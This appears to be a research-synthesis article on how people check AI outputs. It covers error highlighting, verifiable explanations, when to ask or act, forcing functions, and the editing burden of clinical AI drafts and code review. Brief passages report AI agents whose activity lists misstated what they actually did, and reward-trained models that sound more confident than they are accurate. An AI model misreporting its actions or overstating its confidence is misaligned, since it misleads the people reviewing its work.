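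The researchers assigned people at random to three versions of that text. One had no highlights. Another marked possibly false statements in orange and listed, in blue below the text, anything in the prompt that the output had left out. The third had the same marks, plus purple highlights on text that matched the prompt and known sources.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review, people without highlights missed 31% more errors in the first task and 10% more in the second than people with them. The difference was greater for omissions. Participants detected 17% of these without highlights, 54% when errors and omissions were marked, and 48% when purple also marked text that was probably right. The version with purple increased the time by 43% in one task and 61% in the other, while the version without it had no statistically significant effect on time. So marking the text that was probably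 right took up people's time and didn't help them find more omissions.

Even with the missing items listed below the text, people detected only about half of them. That is still about three times as many as without the list, which suggests that a list of omissions is worth building if the program has something to compare the output with. The evidence that the list doesn't slow people down is weaker, because with three groups of about 47 people, a moderate slowdown could easily have gone undetected.

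The highlights were also better than a working product might manage, because the researchers prepared them for a hypothetical tool using both algorithms and human work. They deliberately left some planted errors unmarked, but the article doesn't report results for these separately. Those results would show whether people read unmarked text less carefully, which is the main risk of highlighting.

After the tasks, people in all three groups gave nearly the same answer when asked whether they were now more aware of which errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Gosline, the MIT researcher behind the study, interprets this as possible overconfidence. But their answers may have been accurate. The highlights showed them errors in two particular texts, which doesn't necessarily teach people what to look for in the next one. If they didn't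 learn this, the improvement would disappear once the highlights were removed.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Many programs also show a reason for the proposal, in the hope that users who see a bad reason will reject the answer. Experiments have mostly failed to find this effect. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that checking the explanation in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task. They measured overreliance, the share of the machine's wrong answers that people accept, which is one minus the catch rate.

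In one set of studies, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 people in the first study saw only the suggestion, while the others also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. People who saw the path could check the suggestion just by following the line, whereas the others had to solve the maze themselves.

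On 10 by 10 grids, where the exit was easy to find unaided, the path made no difference to overreliance. It reduced overreliance on 50 by 50 grids. The researchers had also expected a reduction on 25 by 25 grids but didn't find one, so the path may have to save people a lot of effort before it changes what they do. In later studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer earned them more money.

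These results fit the formulas for a confirmation step, in which an explanation is useful if it shortens the checking time k enough. But the maze is an unusually favourable case, because whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its explanation contained a visible mistake, such as a line crossing a wall. A language model explaining a wrong account code may give a sensible reason that contains no visible mistake.

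*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stricter claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let the user verify the answer. Its example of a good explanation is a highlighted sentence from a trusted source stating that Einstein was born in Ulm, which settles where he was born. Its contrasting example is a film review that praises the special effects and then calls the film terrible. A model classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlight may accurately show what influenced the model, but the user still has to read the rest of the review to check whether it is positive.

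Fok and Weld compiled 29 comparisons from earlier studies to see when a person with an AI did better than either alone. The explanation allowed verification in five of them, and the combination did better in all five. It also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three it did so even without explanations, when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published. A stronger test would classify the explanations before the experiment.

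They also point out that a check can sometimes confirm that a solution exists without being able to rule one out. A valid path proves that the maze has a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, a source passage can confirm an extracted value, but it can't confirm that a value is missing from the source.

Another of their variations is useful for any task where the model picks the best of several options. In it, a maze has three exits and the model has to pick the closest. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to the recommended exit won't help much, because the user can't compare it with anything, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would. They didn't test this. An accounting program could similarly show the two or three most plausible codes with the evidence for each, instead of a longer argument for one.

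### Evidence that makes wrong answers more convincing

An explanation that doesn't help users check an output can still persuade them to trust it. Fok and Weld cite studies in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust, in one case regardless of its quality. Welzel and Vincent report that in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations from a language model made people trust both correct and incorrect answers more. Clickable sources worked better, since they led people to rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. In a related study, Kim and colleagues found that a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording.

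Sources and diagrams can also mislead. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between things) trusted wrong model outputs too much when they came with helpful-looking visualizations. Lee and colleagues saw something similar when they watched five graduate students use a chatbot that answers questions about food and health. The chatbot takes its facts from a knowledge graph built from more than 155,000 scientific papers, and tables beside the chat show which facts it retrieved. The researchers planted errors, for example by swapping positive and negative links between chemicals and diseases. Some of the students' behaviour suggested that they anchored on the answer before looking at the evidence and trusted the tables because the tables looked orderly.

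An answer from such a system can be wrong even if it matches the evidence on the screen. The model may misread the retrieved facts, the program may retrieve the wrong ones, or the database may contain a mistake. In one example, a user asks why spinach is good for gout. The table of recognised terms contains gout but not spinach, so the program doesn't look up spinach. To catch the error, the user has to notice that spinach is missing from a table whose entries are all correct.

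VArify, the system that Lee and colleagues then built, shows the evidence before the answer, a kind of forced delay discussed in the next section. Users can trace a claim back through the retrieved facts to a sentence in a paper. They can also correct what the program looked up and ask for a new answer. In a trial, six people with food science experience inspected evidence before they saw the answer and traced discrepancies back to the lookup. Some recognised from their own knowledge that the database was incomplete. The trial was small and qualitative, so it didn't measure what share of errors users caught, and it can't show whether seeing the evidence first leads to fewer wrong approvals.

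It did show a limit that applies to simpler displays too. Users can't tell that an answer lacks a fact if the program didn't retrieve it and they don't already know it. If the contractor had mentioned the cupboard only in a phone call to a colleague, the property manager could have compared the notice with the email line by line and found nothing missing.

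## Deciding when to ask and what the user must do

A good display only helps if the user looks at it, and every request to look is an interruption. Before designing the request, the designer has to decide whether the program should ask the user, carry out the task without asking, or leave the task to the user.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gave a rule for deciding when to ask the user and applied it in LookOut, a Microsoft Research add-on for the email program Outlook. LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something after reading a message. It opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if the probability was high, asked the user if it was moderate, and did nothing if it was low.

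The rule gives each possible outcome a utility between 0 and 1, weights the utilities by probability and picks the option with the highest total. In an invented example, a dental practice has a program that reads patients' emails and can move their appointments. A patient writes that Thursday "might be difficult". The probability that the patient wants to move the appointment is g.

| Option | Utility if the patient wants the move | Utility if not | Expected utility |
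|---|---|---|---|
| Move the appointment | 1 | 0 | g |
| Ask the receptionist | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.1g |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6g |

The program should do nothing when g is below about 29%, move the appointment when g is above about 89%, and ask in between. When g is 60%, for example, asking is worth 0.86, doing nothing 0.64 and moving the appointment 0.60.

Both thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut let users set the utilities themselves, or just the two thresholds.

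Asking has a high utility in the example because the receptionist's answer is assumed to be right. Suppose the receptionist approves half of the unwanted moves without noticing. Asking about an unwanted move is then worth 0.4 instead of 0.8, and asking is the best option only when g is between 55% and 80%. Asking is therefore worthwhile in fewer cases when people answer less carefully.

When the program is uncertain, it can also do only part of the task. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. The dental program could similarly show the receptionist the free slots next to the patient's email.

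### When undo can replace the question

Letting the receptionist put the appointment back with one click changes one number in the table, raising the utility of an unwanted move above 0. Once that utility reaches about 0.76, asking is never the best option, and the program should either move the appointment or leave it alone.

But undo only helps if the receptionist notices the mistake in time. It is useless if nobody looks at Thursday's schedule until the patient arrives, if another patient has taken the slot, or if the program has already texted the new time to the patient. So undo can replace confirmation when the program can restore everything it changed, someone will see the error soon, and nobody outside has acted on it yet. Making a payment, sending a message or deleting something without a backup still requires confirmation.

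A designer can sometimes make a permanent action reversible for a while, for example by holding a text message for ten minutes before sending it. This helps if the receptionist is watching, but otherwise the message is sent as if they had confirmed it.

Shape of AI's *Verification*, a page from a catalogue of design patterns, gives similar advice. It recommends matching the friction to an action's potential harm, scope and reversibility, and using light checks or confirmation after the fact for tasks that are easy to undo. It also suggests letting users turn requests off, as long as the screen makes this clear. Cofounder, one of its examples, shows a bright red alert with the word "dangerous" when the user stops it from always asking. Offering that setting separately for each kind of action would be safer, since a receptionist tired of questions about appointments may not have thought about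 refunds. The catalogue draws on product examples and doesn't test its advice.

### Sorting by confidence

Horvitz's probability was about what the user wanted. A program can similarly estimate the probability that a proposal is right, automatically accept proposals above a confidence threshold, and send the rest to a person.

In the earlier example, 80 of 1,000 invoices had wrong codes. If 800 of the proposals score above the threshold and go unchecked, and 16 of those are wrong, the other 200 contain 64 wrong codes. A clerk who catches 75% of the errors in the 200 misses 16, so 32 invoices stay wrong. Checking all 1,000 with the same care would have left 20. The firm saves 800 checks but ends up with 12 more errors. To avoid the extra errors, the clerk would have to catch 94% of the wrong codes in the 200. That might be possible, because almost a third of those proposals are wrong and the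 clerk has good reason to look closely.

The right threshold depends on how serious an error would be. If an uncaught error wastes half an hour, then by the earlier formula a clerk who takes 15 seconds per check and catches 80% of errors should see any code with more than about a 1% chance of being wrong. If it wastes five minutes, the threshold is about 8%.

These limits make sense only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 99% of proposals scored 99% are right. Training can work against calibration. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the reward models used to train language models tend to favour certainty over accuracy, and that human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct. If 40 of the 800 accepted codes were wrong instead of 16, the total left after review would rise to 50. The clerk would see fewer errors than before, so the review records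 would make the system look better.

Scores can also be calibrated on average but wrong for one group. A new supplier's invoices may look just like those of an old supplier that needs a different code, and the model may give all of them the wrong code with a high score. Nobody reviews proposals that score above the threshold, so these errors aren't caught. The only way to find them before they cause trouble is to have a person check a random sample of the accepted proposals too. A new version of the model may score differently, so the firm should also recheck the threshold after each update.

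### One item, a batch or a plan

When a program does ask, one request can cover a single item, a batch of similar items or a plan with many steps.

Asking the user to confirm each item separately lets them check it against its evidence and reject it without affecting the others, but it produces many requests. Confirming items in a batch lets the user compare them with each other. If 29 invoices from a supplier have one code and the thirtieth has another, the different one is easy to see. But a single button for 200 rows lets the user approve them without reading them.

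Shape of AI suggests having users verify a sample before the program does the rest. Checking even one row will reveal a mistake that affects every row, but a small sample can easily miss scattered mistakes. If 10 of 200 rows are wrong, a random check of 10 rows has about a 59% chance of missing them all.

Approving a plan can catch a misunderstanding before the program has done any expensive work. Replit, a programming tool, asks users to approve a plan before it starts a long build, and Chronicle asks them to approve an outline before it makes a presentation. But a correct plan doesn't guarantee correct execution. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise commercial AI agents. The most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. In one case, the activity list gave 4 July as the start date of a trip, while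 the screenshot showed that the agent had selected 9 July. Anyone who checked only the list would have approved it. (A later section compares how often users of Claude Code, a programming agent, reject plans and single requests.)

For long tasks, the user can also check the work at intervals. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has only about a 60% chance of finishing correctly. If it fails, a user who checks only at the end has to search all ten steps for the first error and wait while the agent redoes the work. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end, but one said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

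Zhou and colleagues extended Horvitz's approach to a series of steps. Their model estimates how long it takes to confirm the state of the work, find the first wrong step and redo what followed. It then places checkpoints where they minimise total expected time. Stretches of unreliable steps need more frequent checks.

They tested this with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. With checkpoints, people took 13.54% less time than when they confirmed only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the checkpoints. The test didn't include confirming every step or approving a plan, so its results can't be used to rank all the options. The model also assumes that a user who looks at a checkpoint will recognise an error. In the earlier study, people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials, sometimes because it wasn't clear what counted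 as one. For example, the agent had booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport.

### What the user has to do

Designers also have to decide what counts as confirming an output. The possible actions demand different things of users, who can complete any of them without checking the output.

| Act | What the user has to do | How to get past it without checking |
|---|---|---|
| One click | Press Accept | Press it out of habit |
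| Choice between alternatives | Pick one of several proposals | Pick the first |
| Filling a blank | Enter a value that the model left out | Guess, or repeat the last value |
| Typing a reason | Explain why the proposal is right | Paste the same sentence every time |
| Answering first | Give an answer before seeing the model's | Enter anything to reveal the model's |
| Forced delay | Wait until the button works | Do something else meanwhile |
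| Second approval | Get another person to agree | Each person relies on the other |

Confirming with one click is fastest, and it is enough when an error would be obvious on the screen. If the program offers alternatives instead, the user can't just click "yes", but this only helps if no answer is preselected and the right one is among the options. The list also needs a "none of these" option, because errors are harder to reject when, for example, an accounting program offers three codes and all of them are wrong.

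Having the user fill in a blank directs their effort to the fact that matters most. It can also reveal an error they haven't noticed. Suppose a clerk has to enter a payment amount from the invoice without seeing the amount the model read. If the clerk types 1,450 and the model read 4,150, the program can stop the payment. Typing one number takes a few seconds, but typing twenty would be tedious.

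Typing a reason is less specific, and long answers aren't necessarily thoughtful. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built a chatbot that required prompts of at least 20 words. They found the length requirement alone was easy to get around, so they added a filter for repeated text.

Answering before seeing the model's answer is the most demanding option for a single user, because it means doing the task by hand. The model saves none of that time, and its answer serves as a second opinion. This can be worthwhile for a diagnosis but makes no sense for a tool that a firm bought to process invoices faster, although the firm could still require it for the one field where an error would be expensive.

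A second person who checks independently adds another chance of catching an error. If two people each miss 40% of errors independently, 16% will get past both. If the second person approves whatever the first has signed, 40% will still get through. The separate audit in the InkSync study caught many errors that the warnings alone had not, but the auditors knew their task was to find errors.

### Forcing people to think

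Having users answer before they see the AI's output and forcing them to wait are both cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgement at the moment of decision. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate substitute that tasted similar. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it suggested replacing a different one.

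In the two ordinary designs, people immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation, and one design also showed a confidence score when the AI was uncertain. In the forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds. Another group had no AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs undid only part of the harm from a wrong suggestion. For the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

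Across all questions, people found the right ingredient about as often with the forcing designs (57%) as with the ordinary ones (56%). Since the forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong, they probably also led people to reject some correct suggestions. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to reject a correct answer. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether making people wait works better than making them answer first.

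According to the paper's abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings show a milder dislike. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), although there were no significant differences in trust or in willingness to use the system often. The clearer evidence is a correlation in which people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when its AI was wrong. A vendor who chooses a design by user satisfaction may therefore let more errors through.

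The benefit also varied between people. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait made the best overall decision 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For the others, the shares were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups got better at finding the right ingredient.

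The participants were paid online workers who spent about 15 minutes on an unfamiliar task with an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. A clerk who faces the same 30-second wait for months, with a model that is rarely wrong, may well learn to do something else during the wait.

### Newer tests with language models

Experiments with language models support cognitive forcing less strongly. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks. For each task, a model had prepared a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step.

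One group only had to click "Proceed". A second group had to pick a step of the plan and identify an assumption behind it. A third had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A fourth did both the second and third groups' tasks. Everyone then wrote feedback, which the researchers compared with the planted errors.

The group asked about assumptions had the lowest rate of accepting faulty drafts, and according to the abstract, this question reduced overreliance most effectively. But the group's rate was significantly lower only than that of the group asked the what-if question, not that of the group that just clicked "Proceed". When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the question about assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than the plain button. Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment doesn't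 justify putting such a question in a product.

It may also have underestimated the effect of the questions. Every group had to write feedback and could earn a bonus for quality, so even people with the plain button had a reason to look for errors. The forcing questions had no right or wrong answers, so people could get past them with any plausible choice. Users found the what-if question more helpful, although the people who got it accepted faulty drafts most often.

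Chen and Gero compared six kinds of friction in short writing tasks with 24 people. In one version, users drafted their own response before the chatbot replied. In another, they could reveal the chatbot's text for only 15 seconds at a time, and in a third, they had to hold down four keys to read it. All six made the work slower and more demanding, and gave users a stronger sense that the text was their own. The study didn't measure whether users caught more errors. The results suggest that friction helps when users put the effort into the task but gets in the way when they put it into operating the interface. Holding down four keys, for example, can take effort without making users check the text. Before the study, Chen and Gero dropped designs with a long wait because it seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and risked feeling like a punishment.

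It is still unclear whether a delay helps because of the time itself or because of what people do during it. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) compares access that users unlock through their own effort with access that opens after a similar delay regardless of what they do.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing interventions didn't reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking). Forcing may therefore have the least effect on the people who most need prompting to think.

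A program might instead add friction only when a user's behaviour suggests that they aren't checking. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people working with a chatbot that gave them planted misinformation. People who accepted more of it tended to skip the task instructions and copy whole sections. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but still accepted the false answer. These are correlations, and the study didn't test whether interrupting such users helps. But they suggest that a prompt to "think again" isn't enough if the user only goes back to the same chatbot for reassurance. A prompt that opens the source document would give the user something independent to check against.

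### A decision table

The table below bases its recommendations on stakes, reversibility and visibility. An error is visible if the user would notice it without looking, either while they can still undo the action or, if the action is permanent, in the proposal. The recommendations rest more on comparing the effort of asking with the effort of undoing than on experiments, and anyone using a forcing step should first test it with planted errors.

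| Stakes | Undo possible? | Error visible? | What the program should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Yes | Act, show the change and offer undo | Sorting email into folders |
| Low | Yes | No | Act, and have a person check a random sample | Tagging archived documents |
| Low | No | Yes | Ask for one click, in batches if the items are alike | Sending appointment reminders |
| Low | No | No | Accept above a tested confidence threshold and send the rest to a person | Choosing which newsletter a customer gets |
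| High | Yes | Yes | Ask for approval of the plan, then show the result with undo | Restructuring a code project with good tests |
| High | Yes | No | Ask about each item, with the source beside it and a blank for the decisive value | Entering a drug allergy in a patient's record |
| High | No | Yes | Ask about each item immediately before it takes effect, showing the exact content | Publishing a price change to customers |
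| High | No | No | Have the user answer first or a second person check independently; otherwise leave the task to people | Paying a supplier whose bank details have changed |

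## What checking costs the people who do it

The cost formula treated checking time, k, as a single number, but checking involves several steps, and a designer who times only the reading will underestimate k. Suppose a patient asks a clinic whether she can take ibuprofen with her new tablets, and the program drafts a reply that says yes. A nurse reads the draft in a few seconds, but he also has to find out who the patient is and what the new tablets are, then compare the answer with evidence such as her medication list and latest kidney results. If the answer is wrong, he has to fix it, which the formula counts separately as f. If the message interrupted another task, he also needs time to find his place again.

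Drafts take time to read even when the nurse doesn't use them. If he spends r seconds reading each draft and uses a share u of them, he spends r/u seconds reading for every draft he uses. At 10 seconds per draft and 20% use, that is 50 seconds, so the feature saves time overall only if the drafts he uses save him more than 50 seconds of writing each, on average.

Edit logs show corrections and little else. A nurse who opens the chart, checks the kidney results and sends the draft unchanged leaves the same edit record as one who sends it without opening the chart.

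### Drafted replies to patients

The first trials of drafted replies to patients didn't find the time savings seen in data extraction. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* covered 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health. Physicians with drafts spent longer reading messages, took as long as before to reply and sent longer replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 pilot by Garcia and colleagues, in which 162 participants used 20% of the drafts on average. Their reading and writing times didn't change, but in a survey of 73 people, scores for task load and work exhaustion fell significantly.

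Clinicians rarely sent a draft without editing it. In another pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, they used 17.5% of the drafts, and only 2.6% with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that clinicians in the real-world pilots up to 2025 used few drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and often felt relieved whether or not they had saved time. According to the review, an extra item to read matters in this setting because inbox work already redirects clinicians' attention constantly, which studies have associated with lower efficiency.

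Most AI-drafted replies to patients went unused at a large health system in New York City. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed logs for 75 staff from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and better prompts raised the share from 12% to 20%. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. The program drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. The 19.4% is probably a share of the drafts for answered messages, since otherwise nearly every reply would have started from a draft. If so, staff used only about 4% of all drafts.

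Turnaround time fell by 6.76%, although staff needed slightly more steps per message. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per message and cautions that the effort of reviewing drafts may offset it. Staff left four messages unanswered for every one they answered, so glancing at each of those four drafts for five seconds would cancel the saving.

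Designers can avoid most of this waste by having the program write a draft only when the user asks for one. The user then waits a few seconds for each draft, but doesn't have to read a suggested reply to a simple "thank you".

### What the Dartmouth study measured

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tried to estimate the editing load without showing drafts to working clinicians. They had a model draft a reply to a patient's message and compared it with a reply that a clinician had written. A second model checked each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. Sentences without a match count as additions the clinician would have to make, and draft content that matches nothing in the clinician's reply counts as deletions.

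Suppose the draft has eight sentences, the clinician wrote four, and two sentences match. The draft covers 50% of what the clinician wanted (its recall), and 25% of the draft is usable (its precision). The study combines the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 33%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 26%, with a prompt that described the themes clinicians usually cover. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task scored 25%. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret these scores as a 25–26% reduction in clinicians' edits.

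The arithmetic shows that this reduction is measured against a useless draft, not a blank page. In the eight-sentence example, a useless draft would require eight deletions and four additions, or 12 edits. The actual draft requires six deletions and two additions, or eight edits, which is 33% fewer. But a clinician starting from nothing would write only four sentences. If additions and deletions count equally, a draft takes fewer edits than starting from nothing only when more than half of it is usable. Gemini's best drafts had a precision of 20% and a recall of 43%. For every 100 sentences that clinicians wanted, such drafts would supply 43 and add about 170 to delete. They would save effort only if deleting a sentence took less than about a quarter of the effort of writing one, not counting the effort of reading it first.

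On the other hand, the score may overstate how much clinicians would edit, because they wrote their replies without seeing the drafts. A clinician might well leave in a friendly sentence that they wouldn't have written, as the physicians in San Diego did. Clinicians' replies also differ a lot. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored only 24%, so a low score doesn't mean that a draft is bad.

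According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, physicians may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than they would need to write them, but the study didn't time anyone. The article says future work will measure how long doctors spend editing. About 144,000 of the 146,000 conversations it describes were training data. The test sets had between 100 and 300 messages each, and Gemini's score comes from the set of 100, whose messages were partly synthetic. The hospital network wasn't using the models to answer patients.

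Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says in the article that physicians he works with report that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks that editing 75% of a message may take longer than writing it, and guesses that the benefit becomes substantial when physicians edit less than 30%. These are reasonable guesses, but someone should test them by timing physicians as they work.

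The study's most useful finding for designers is the kind of editing the drafts needed. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models with a minimal prompt did so in only 2%. The models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. In one case, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug was worried about constant nausea. The draft said the drug might take some adjustment in diet, and a physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. To write that short question, the physician had to think through the case from the beginning, so a count of changed words would understate the work.

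### Notes drafted from consultations

With an ambient scribe, the doctor decides when to record, so the program doesn't fill the inbox with drafts nobody asked for. The doctor was also in the room, so remembering the context is easy if they check the note straight away, but it will be harder after another 25 patients.

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, found few measurements of editing. In simulations, clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. In normal practice, by comparison, a study of 3,442 physicians cited in *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* found that those with a scribe spent a total of 4.8 minutes per visit on notes, down from 5.3. Physicians without one meanwhile went from 5.0 to 4.7, so the scribe accounts for only about 12 seconds of the change. Doctors in real clinics must therefore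 either edit much faster than those in simulations or check less, and the times don't show which.

How researchers define documentation also affects the result. In the simulation study *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a scribe reduced the time spent on documentation by 69.1%, from 36.3% of the consultation to 11.2%. But clinicians also had to review and edit the note, and the consultation was not significantly shorter.

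Family doctors who use AI scribes report making many corrections. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 UK general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used a scribe. Of these users, 44% found errors in 10–30% of their documentation, or three to nine faulty notes a day for a doctor who sees 30 patients. About 41% corrected nearly all the documentation, while 16% corrected a tenth of it or less. Users reported the most trouble when several people were in the room or the patient had a complex history, which are also the cases where checking takes longest. Even so, 80% said they spent less time on documentation. The respondents were volunteers who gave their own estimates, and they could report only the errors they noticed.

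Checking can remove many errors. According to O'Kane and colleagues, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But that figure comes from an older kind of tool, which writes down what somebody dictates, so a mistake usually appears as a wrong word on the page. A scribe with a language model also decides what to leave out. One evaluation in the review found that 3.45% of the sentences in transcripts were wrongly missing from the notes, and that 1.47% of the sentences in notes were invented. Since omissions are hard to spot, doctors can't count on review removing nearly nine tenths of the errors in these notes. (The next section covers physicians who missed planted errors in drafted replies.)

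### Feeling relieved and saving time

Several randomized trials have measured both time and how clinicians feel. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial that assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual way of working. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a Wisconsin trial in which 66 clinicians received a scribe in three waves in random order, and Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports the results. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (2026), Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues had 160 clinicians at Duke try two products in random order.

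| Trial | Measured time | Reported burden |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Note-writing time 9.5% lower with Nabla than in the control group; no significant change with DAX | Lower task load, by about 32 points out of 400 with Nabla and 40 with DAX |
| Wisconsin | 0.36 hours (22 minutes) less documentation a day | Less work exhaustion |
| Duke | One product 3.19 minutes a day faster than the other; little effect on after-hours work | Lower burnout scores with both |

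The Los Angeles result for DAX is the clearest case of task load falling without a matching time saving. Physicians saved no measurable time with DAX, but their task load fell at least as much as it did with the product that saved some. They knew which group they were in, so some of the relief may reflect their hopes. Physicians also used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the average time saving understates the saving on a single note. HealthDay's *Background AI Scribe Can Help Doctors During Patient Visits* puts that small average at 41 seconds with Nabla, compared with 18 seconds in the control group.

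Clinicians can also overestimate the time they save. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, logs showed that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, but most participants said they saved hours a week outside clinic time. The gap is wide, though the two figures cover different groups and slightly different kinds of work.

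Some settings show useful savings. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, an AI scribe was associated with 72.6 seconds less documentation per patient, or about 24 minutes over a 20-patient shift, though the study wasn't randomized. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the evidence for time savings as low-certainty, and its estimate is compatible with anything from a large saving to a moderate loss.

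The relief can still be real. Correcting a note may be less tiring than writing one, even if it takes just as long, and a doctor who isn't typing can look at the patient. For a clinic that is losing doctors to burnout, this may be reason enough to buy the software. But it would be a mistake to assume that doctors who feel relief also have time for more work.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

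Programmers check a model's code while they write, and usually a colleague reviews it again before it joins the shared code. The code arrives as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the colleague can comment on, approve or refuse. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI tools made programmers 21–56% faster in experiments on isolated tasks, but 19% slower in the largest field study of experienced open-source developers. These figures include any time the programmers spent checking the code, but don't show how long that took or how the tools affect the colleague who reviews it.

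A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests. By the end of the study, an active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

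The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, because the company also had more people writing code. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total had roughly tripled, the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

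The remaining reviews appear to have become less thorough. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals, which had no written comment, roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for careful reading, with the extra work going to quick approvals and AI tools. This evidence is indirect, because a reviewer may read the code carefully before approving it silently.

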